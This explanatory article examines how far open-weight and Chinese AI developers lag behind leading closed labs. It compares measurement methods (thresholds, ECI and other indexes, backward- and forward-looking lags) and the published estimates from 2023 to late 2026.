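# How quickly followers catch up with the leading AI laboratories

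## What does it mean to say that one AI developer is four months behind another?

A few companies build the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. One company releases a model that beats every earlier model on tests of mathematics, programming or scientific knowledge, and some months later a second company releases one that does about as well. The time between the two releases is the second company's lag. People cite estimates of this lag when they argue about competition between the United States and China or about the worth of freely downloadable models.

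The gap between AI developers is usually reported as one number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the best freely downloadable models were an average of four months behind the best models that were not freely downloadable between January and May 2026. The same data can support an estimate of four months or six, depending on what counts as catching up.

The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. The leader at each level of capability is the developer that reached it first, and those that reach it later are followers, so a company can lead in programming and follow in mathematics. A lag is the time between the leader and a follower reaching the same level, while a gap is the difference in score between two models on the same date. Converting one into the other is not straightforward.

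OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their strongest models closed. Customers send requests to the company's servers and never see the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, publish the parameters for anyone to download but seldom publish the training data or code. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most people who download an open-weight model cannot run it. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips.

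Most studies of followers compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is convenient but leaves out followers whose models are closed, such as Meta with Muse Spark.

A developer makes a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then makes it useful by rewarding good answers and discouraging bad ones. Since late 2024, much of post-training has consisted of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for safety and often uses it internally for a while. The blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch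 in April 2026. Nearly all lag estimates compare release dates, because outsiders rarely know the earlier dates.

A follower has three ways to reach a leader's level. It can use more training compute, meaning more arithmetic operations. It can use better methods or data, so that the same compute yields a more capable model. Or it can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Kimi K3 probably benefited from all three. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data. Moonshot claims that design changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute and data into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. scaling01 attributes some of the recent Chinese gains to distillation, but admits that nobody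 knows how much.

A developer can therefore lag in capability without lagging in algorithms. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute beside its capability scores. It gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, a score of 148.2 and about 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, has a score of 147.4 and, on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative, 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot thus reached about the same level six and a half months after xAI, on roughly 1% of the compute. Either it got far more out of each operation or it had help from other companies' outputs, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. A shortage of compute can also cause a lag, since a follower with the leader's exact recipe but a tenth of its chips would still reach the same level later.

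### Starting and stopping a clock

The most direct way to calculate a lag is to fix a score on one test, say 60%, and measure the time from the day the first closed model passes it to the day the first open-weight model does. An analyst who sets a threshold at every five percentage points gets many lags from a single test, but a strong open-weight release will be the first to pass several thresholds at once. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one test, it makes sense to count the pair only once so that a single release doesn't dominate the average.

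OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, and it crossed several thresholds that no earlier model had crossed. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 crossed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later.

The threshold method assumes very little, but it requires both models, and every rival that might have reached the threshold before them, to have been evaluated on the same standard test, or benchmark. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A lag timed from a score on a 2023 test can't be carried over to a 2026 test, because the newer test has no equivalent score.

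### One score from many tests

The index method gets round this by estimating a single ability score for each model from its results on many tests. The statistics come from educational testing, where they go under the name of item response theory. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains the idea with a group of students who sit a number of exam questions: from the pattern of right and wrong answers one can work out how competent each student is and, at the same time, how hard each question is. Put models in the place of students. The simplest version has one formula:

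p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, and p is the probability that the model gets it right. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% when ability is one unit below. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because each question is described by only one number, its difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers together.

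CAISI sets the scale so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. In its spring 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the same idea to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its answers to single questions. It gives each benchmark a slope α as well as a difficulty D, so that a model of capability C should score σ(α(C − D)). The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a shallow slope, the expected score rises from 39% for a model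 at 140 to 59% for a model at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steeper slope, it rises from 25% to 72% over the same range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ECI and fits it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models scored on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have scores on both to establish the benchmarks' relative difficulty. The fit does not use release dates or compute figures, so any rise in ECI scores over time comes from the benchmark results alone. The scale has no upper limit, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

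The lag on an index is the time since the leaders first passed the followers' current best score. On a graph of each group's best score to date against time, it is the horizontal distance from the followers' line today back to the leaders' line.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A follower could be level with the leaders at coding and a year behind at something else, and the index would show a single lag somewhere in between. The index also leaves out what a model costs to run and how much text it generates before reaching an answer.

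The scores change as new results come in. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in the table Epoch AI used for its study of January to May 2026, but 154.6 in the table it used in September. At the frontier's recent pace, two points equal about seven weeks of progress, so lags estimated from these scores are not accurate to the nearest week.

### Which day counts

Measuring the lag horizontally is difficult because progress comes in jumps, and a follower's model almost always falls between two of the leaders' models. Counting from the closed model just below it overstates the lag, and counting from the one just above understates it.

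R1's measured lag depends on which index is used. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, which also rests on item response theory. For R1 he gets 130 days, the same as the count from o1-preview above. On ECI, Epoch AI has o1-preview at 135.8, R1 at 139.7 and the full o1, which it dates to 17 December 2024, at 142.7. The first closed model to equal or exceed R1 is then o1, and Raschka's rule gives 34 days. The two results differ only because the Progress Index puts o1-preview above R1 and ECI puts it below.

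scaling01 deals with this by reporting both ends of the bracket, and beside them a figure from smooth trend lines through each side's best models. The lines treat leader and follower alike and reflect the longer run, though they would also hide a sudden break in the pattern. For R1 on ECI the bracket runs from 34 to 130 days. The familiar 130 days is its upper end, and a fair description of the time DeepSeek took to pass OpenAI's first reasoning models.

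Lags also change when nobody releases anything. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, so Raschka puts the lag at release at 64 days. On 3 December, Kimi's score was still 337 and no open-weight model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had reached the level "within 93 days", although the weights had appeared after 64.

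A lag measured in this way grows by one day each day and drops when a better follower appears. An average over release days includes only the low points. Epoch AI averages over every day in its period, which gives a longer lag from the same releases. Neither method is wrong, but their figures do not belong in the same series.

### Looking back and looking forward

Kimi's 93 days are a backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level. They do not measure Kimi's distance from the best model of the day. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points to Kimi's 337, and no open-weight model had come near it. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. An analyst can measure the backward-looking lag today, but must either forecast the forward-looking lag or wait for the follower to reach that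 level.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ a great deal. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated an ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The backward-looking lag was then 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months by the trend lines. (Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, which falls between the same two models.) To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161. Chinese models were projected to reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview came out, with a 90% band from just under nine months to just over fourteen. The two lags would be equal if leaders and followers advanced along parallel straight lines. They differ when the lines diverge, and also when the leader has just jumped above its own trend, as Anthropic probably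 had with Mythos Preview.

One can measure a forward-looking lag without forecasting by recording how long followers took to reach each threshold that a leader has crossed. But averaging only the completed gaps understates the lag for recent thresholds, because it leaves out those that followers have not yet reached. Suppose that a closed model crosses three thresholds on 1 June. By 1 December an open-weight model has crossed one after two months and another after five, and none has crossed the third. The two completed gaps average three and a half months. The third gap is already six months long, so the average of all three must be at least about four and a third months and may be much higher. The bias is worse for more recent thresholds. Of the thresholds that leaders crossed last month, the average can include only those that followers matched within a month. Followers will therefore always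 seem to have sped up recently, even if they have not.

The usual remedy is the backward-looking view, which dates each lag by when the follower closed it. R1's 130-day lag then counts toward January 2025 rather than September 2024. Lags that are still open are missing from every year's figure in the same way, so the years can be compared fairly. The drawbacks are that the newest figure describes lags that began months earlier, and that a capability followers never match would never enter the record.

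### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average and scored 8 ECI points lower, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. These two figures look inconsistent. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and its earlier analysis put the pace since April 2024 at about 15. At either rate, a rise of 8 points takes between six and seven months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

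The explanation is that the lag allows for uncertainty in the scores and the gap does not. To calculate the gap, Epoch AI uses its best estimates of the scores, subtracts the best open-weight score from the best closed score on each day, and averages the differences. To calculate the lag, it draws new sets of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with repeats, and refits the whole index to each set. If the open-weight model scores higher than an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up with that model.

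A model that is probably weaker can pass that test. Kimi K2.5, for example, scores 148.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. On these best estimates K2.5 falls short, so its lag on the day of release is measured from GPT-5's release in August 2025, almost six months earlier. But if K2.5 scores higher than GPT-5 in one refit in twenty, which seems likely because K2.5's own interval runs from 145 to 155, GPT-5 counts as matched. The lag is then measured from the release of the next closed model that is clearly better, which shortens it by the time between GPT-5's release and that model's.

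Epoch AI also reports that the average lag grows from four months to six under a strict rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate. This explains most of the difference. The remaining weeks may well come from the jumps between releases. Epoch AI counts back only to the last day before a better closed model appeared, which gives the shortest lag that the jumps allow, whereas dividing 8 points by a yearly rate assumes steady progress. Epoch AI does not break the difference down, so this last part is an inference.

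Both figures are valid, but they answer different questions. Four months is the age of the newest frontier model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. Six months is how long ago the leaders were most probably where the followers are now. The lenient rule, which gives the four-month figure, also produces a shorter measured lag when the data are poor. If testers run an open-weight model on fewer benchmarks, its score becomes less certain, so it beats later frontier models by chance in more of the refits and appears to have caught up with a later one.

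### Luck, worn-out tests and bad hosts

Luck tends to play a part in which model crosses a threshold first. Scores vary from run to run, so when several models are close to a threshold, the one that happens to have a good run is recorded as the first to cross it. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early and makes open models appear further behind than they are.

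Saturated tests, by contrast, make the lag look smaller than it is. On the three mathematics contests in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%, 96% and 96%, against 100%, 96% and 99% for GPT-5.5. On a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, while CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32% from part of the set. Very hard tests are uninformative too, because models of quite different ability all score close to zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, their fit overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

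Models that nobody tested can bias the result in either direction. The measured lag is too short if the first closed model able to pass a threshold never took the test, and too long if the first capable open-weight model is missing. Analysts discard comparisons where they suspect this, so the method involves more judgement than it appears to. An index also needs a minimum number of results before it can score a model. The table behind the four-month figure lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, without a score. This made no difference, because V4 Pro's score by September was lower than that of Kimi K2.6, which was already out. Models that leading developers have built but not released are a more serious omission, and Epoch AI names them as one reason its estimate may understate the true gap. The other is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because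 their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

The measured lag also depends on who runs the model. A tester who wants to keep its questions secret may avoid the developer's own service and use an outside host that promises to keep no data. Small faults in that host's software can lower an open-weight model's scores without anyone noticing, which makes the measured lag longer. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud hardware, with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. That check would catch a badly broken installation, but it is weaker evidence about long programming tasks, because a fault that never shows in a short answer to a science question could build up over hundreds of steps.

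## How far behind have followers been on general measures since 2023?

In 2024 the usual estimate was about a year. Ben Cottier and his colleagues at Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model performed about as well as closed models had a year earlier. TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, took about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Most estimates since then fall between two and seven months. Followers seem to have become faster after 2023, but by less than this comparison suggests, because many of the later analysts measure the lag from a different starting point.

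### Llama's two lags

Raschka gives the same Llama model a lag of 71 days. His count and Epoch AI's 16-month count both end on 23 July 2024, when Meta published the weights, but they start fourteen months apart. Epoch AI counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 until an open-weight model matched it. Raschka worked back from Llama's score to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

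The 16-month and 71-day lags differ because Llama was slightly better than GPT-4. In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, GPT-4 has 126 points, Llama 128.1 and GPT-4o 128.4. The leaders took fourteen months to get from 126 to 128.4, so requiring two more points moves the starting date by over a year. The 16 months are how long open-weight developers took to reproduce GPT-4, while the 71 days are how long Llama's level of capability had existed when Llama came out.

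Small changes to the rule change both numbers. With Epoch AI's allowance for statistical uncertainty, DeepSeek-V2 had caught up with GPT-4 by May 2024, after about 14 months, although it scored 125 points to GPT-4's 126. Llama was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of that summer, only 33 days after Anthropic released it. One release can also close a long lag and a short one at the same time. According to the discussion under the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models*, DeepSeek V4 Pro closes a five-month lag behind Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and a lag of eight or nine months behind Grok 4 on the same test.

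### Three averages from one index

Open-weight models matched the frontier for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which raised the best closed score from 130 to nearly 137 in a day. The full o1 followed in December. In a comparison last updated in February 2025, Epoch AI found that o1 beat Phi-4, then the best open-weight model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. By the time of that update, DeepSeek had released R1, which brought open-weight models to within three ECI points of o1.

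With swings this large, the average depends heavily on how it is calculated. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months, which it rounds to three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch AI calculated the lag by measuring the time between the open and closed lines at each score level, then averaging over the levels. The long delay before an open model matched GPT-4 has little weight in this average because the leaders gained only two or three points in that time.

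Epoch AI also compared Chinese with American models, using data to December 2025, and found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This time it averaged over days, so every month that the leaders spent near GPT-4's level counts in full. The comparison also excludes Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that had briefly closed the lag for open-weight models as a group. A Chinese model counted as level with an American one only if it came within one ECI point, a tighter tolerance than the statistical uncertainty in most scores. Epoch AI notes that the US-China gap closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference between 3.5 and seven months therefore probably comes from the averaging.

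Epoch AI describes the average lag of four months for January to May 2026 as "slightly larger" than the three months it found in October. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the interval around the October estimate already included four months, and Epoch AI switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days between the two estimates. It also warned in October that the latest part of its graph probably exaggerated the lag, because several new open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, had too few test results to receive a score.

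### Task lengths and single releases

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's results and puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models have a time horizon 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model with the average lag behind it would have a time horizon of about seven hours.

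The doubling times are hard to reconcile with a fixed lag. Mozilla gives open-weight models a doubling time of only 3.9 months, and they would catch up with the leading models in about eleven months if both groups kept to their rates. However, scaling01 puts the leading models' doubling time at roughly four months, which is almost the same as Mozilla's figure for open-weight models and would leave the gap nearly unchanged. Mozilla labels its computation a simplified reproduction, so its 4.4-month figure is best treated as a rough check on Epoch AI's.

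Mozilla has also reported the gap in performance rather than time. When it announced the first edition in July 2026, it wrote that the gap between open and proprietary systems had narrowed to 3%. The September edition also gives the gap in ECI points, which are easier to convert into time. It was five points on 1 September, or a little over four months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

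Raschka's lags for single releases vary more than the averages do. Llama was 71 days behind and R1 130, and later Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind, because it matched a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, and on 3 December it was 177 days behind the frontier, while the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind. Without the Chinese developers, the open-weight lag would therefore have been almost twice as long.

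DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, shows how much a model's measured lag can depend on the tests used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, the headline score of Artificial Analysis. It gives V3 a lag of 9.8 months, the longest of any record-setting open-weight model, because V3's nearest closed equivalent on the index is Claude 3 Opus. On ECI, V3 scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the first closed models to beat V3 were OpenAI's first reasoning models, released about three and a half months before it. The Intelligence Index applies the hard tests of 2026 to models from 2023 and 2024, and yaroslavvb acknowledges that the weakest of these models score so low that their order is noisy. He removed one small model, Solar Mini, because the index had placed it above open-weight models that were plainly stronger.

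### Does the lag halve with each generation?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and AI industries. They argue that with each generation of models, open-weight developers take half as long as in the previous one to match the generation's first closed model. Because benchmarks saturate, they divide the history of language models into three eras, and choose models and tests for each, instead of using one continuous series. To combine the tests, they set an era's best result to 100, scale the others to it, and average them with equal weights.

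The first era, early scaling, runs from 2022 to 2024. Its tests are school-level word problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 75.7 on the composite, and Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, scores 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap a year later with a score of 86. The reasoning era begins with o1-preview and has harder tests, such as the AIME mathematics contest and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert questions. DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 update made up the difference 8.5 months after o1-preview. The current era, of agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, begins with Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

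Cloutier and colleagues did much of the measurement carefully. They ran most of the tests themselves, and they ran the open-weight models on the software and hardware in use when each came out. For the agent era, they chose newer tests, which developers had had less chance to train on. They admit that the choice of tests was partly a matter of "personal taste".

Still, the halving is based on three points, each of which depends on the authors' choices. If 8.5 months is half the first era's figure, the first era lasted 17 months. Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap nearly 20 months after 30 November 2022, the date Epoch AI gives for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Llama may not have been the first open-weight model to do so. Its composite score is ten points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and DeepSeek-V2 was already well past GPT-3.5 Turbo on ECI in May 2024. An end date in May would make the first era about 17 months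 long.

The second era is a bigger problem for the claim. On both ECI and the Progress Index, the original R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) after o1-preview's release. Cloutier and colleagues get 8.5 months because R1 falls short on their chosen tests and they measure the lag to its successor instead. With 4.3 months for the second era and 4.8 for the third, the lag does not halve.

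The third point depends on which model is treated as the leader. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 17 days after Opus 4.5, scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the authors' own tests. They still start the era with Opus 4.5 because, they say, most experts regard its reliability as the beginning of useful agents. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is about 30% less than 8.5 months.

The composite also favours some followers. Kimi K3 scores higher on it than Claude Fable 5, yet Cloutier and colleagues write that they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks, since developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. The article promotes the firm's financial models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the firm has a reason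 to publish a memorable rule because it attracts subscribers, though it is hard to say in which direction this would bias the result.

Only the large drop in the lag between the first era and the later two remains, and even that looks different when the lag is counted in the leaders' releases instead of in months. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leading developers released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. If the first catch-up took nearly 20 months, the three catch-ups lasted about 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 release intervals. Followers now match a given model in fewer months, but the leaders release about as many newer models in that time as they did before.

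### Shrinking, steady or growing?

In date order, the estimates do not become steadily shorter or longer:

| Date | Who measured | Models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Best open-weight against closed | Time to match an earlier closed model | About 12 months; 16 for Llama 3.1 405B to match GPT-4 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight against closed, from January 2023 | ECI, averaged over score levels | 3.5 months |
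| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American, from 2023 | ECI, averaged over days | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight against closed, January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months; 6 under the strict rule |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 23 record-setting open-weight models | Intelligence Index 4.1 | 2.2 to 9.8 months; 3.4 for the newest |
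| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 against American models | ECI; Intelligence Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months; 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | First closed model of an era and the first open-weight model to match it | Own composite of tests | 8.5 months, then 4.8 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight against closed | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B, R1, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days |

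The lag has shrunk since 2023. Epoch AI's scores show this when the lag is measured from the release of a leading model to the release of the first open-weight model with a higher score. It was about 16 months for GPT-4, seven for o1, nine for o3 and eight and a half for GPT-5. Counting the updated R1, which scored half a point below o1, would reduce the o1 lag to five months. Nearly all the improvement came between GPT-4 and o1, and there has been none since.

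ECI and the Intelligence Index show opposite trends in the lag since the summer of 2024. On ECI, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model that summer, and the lag has since grown to several months. On the Intelligence Index, the lag began to shrink that summer. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to this lag and found that it would reach zero on the date in the title.

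Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not believe his own forecast. He repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis publishes results, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the apparent catching up was in programming. Open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two on the coding index, but the lag grew moderately on most of the other tests.

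This explains much of the disagreement between the indexes. According to scaling01, tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis chooses the weights by hand. ECI relies less on such choices and covers more kinds of ability. In scaling01's projections, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but the trend lines for ECI never cross. Followers have gained ground in programming, but an index that gives it so much weight will show them catching up faster than they are in general.

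The gap also depends on which developers are compared. On scaling01's ECI trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8, so Z.ai is slowly catching up with OpenAI but falling further behind Anthropic. Anthropic's rate relies on an estimated score for Claude Mythos Preview, but without that model it is 18.1 points a year, still the fastest of the four. Each company's trend line is based on few releases, and because scaling01 plotted the Chinese companies that had done best, the lines probably overstate followers' progress somewhat.

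The view that the lag was growing became more common in the autumn of 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said Chinese models could be up to nine months behind, compared with the three to six months that it attributed to Mozilla in September. It gave two causes: the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

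Both causes are plausible, but the nine-month figure is poorly supported. Tom's Hardware doesn't say who calculated it and makes it conditional on the distillation defences working. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only hacking ability, but the article presents it as general. Part of the 18-point gap on the Intelligence Index arose because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

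Newer general estimates are scarce. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no study from between May and the end of October that updates the four-month average. Specialised studies from those months found longer lags, including the cyber estimate and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In Raschka's general count, published on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Dborin's line was supposed to reach zero that day.

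The 93-day figure is a backward-looking lag, so it doesn't contradict the nine-month forecast. If Chinese models take nine months to match Claude Fable 5.2, the first will do so around the summer of 2027.

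## Do followers do as well on tests they could not prepare for?

A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, or on close imitations of them. Both are harder with a held-out benchmark, because its operators keep the questions private. If followers prepare for public tests more than leaders do, their lag should be longer on held-out ones.

In 2026 the group that runs WeirdML looked for this difference in an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. They applied the threshold method to nine public and eight private benchmarks, which gave about 110 data points. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. Heavier preparation for public tests can't explain that growth, because it would have made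 the public lag shorter.

Some of the private benchmarks in this comparison are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and testing a closed model on the "semi-private" ARC-AGI puzzles means sending them to the developer's servers. Both kinds of exposure help closed models, so they may make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Faults at the outside hosts that the WeirdML group, METR and Epoch AI use for open-weight models may also make it look longer.

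Six of the nine public tests rely at least partly on scores that developers or volunteers submitted, whereas a single organisation ran each of the private tests. Some of the difference between 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months may therefore come from who marked the tests. The group also let an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make the first judgement on which data points to accept, and overruled it only to include data it had rejected.

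The group suspects that the lag on real work is longer still, because developers practise on the kinds of task found in public and private benchmarks, and because the large closed laboratories get more varied data and more feedback from paying customers. It labels this as speculation.

On general indexes, R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days. But in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), the WeirdML group found that neither R1 nor its May 2025 update had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on WeirdML's tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview, no other open-weight model had caught up either. The test had only 19 tasks, and the group called its conclusions tentative.

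### Two months behind or eight?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro avoids the hosting problem because CAISI ran the weights itself. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. The two held-out benchmarks were the semi-private questions of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and PortBench, which CAISI wrote. In PortBench, the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes.

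| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
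| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | Estimated ability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. But the results DeepSeek chose to publish put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which means odds of about 12 to 1 on a given task. Opus 4.6 leads it by 199 points, or odds of three to one. V4 Pro is only 51 points above GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models, and the intervals around the two scores overlap.

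DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier, not two, as Chris McGuire notes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. DeepSeek's paper compares V4's reasoning with that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This narrows the disagreement to three to six months versus eight.

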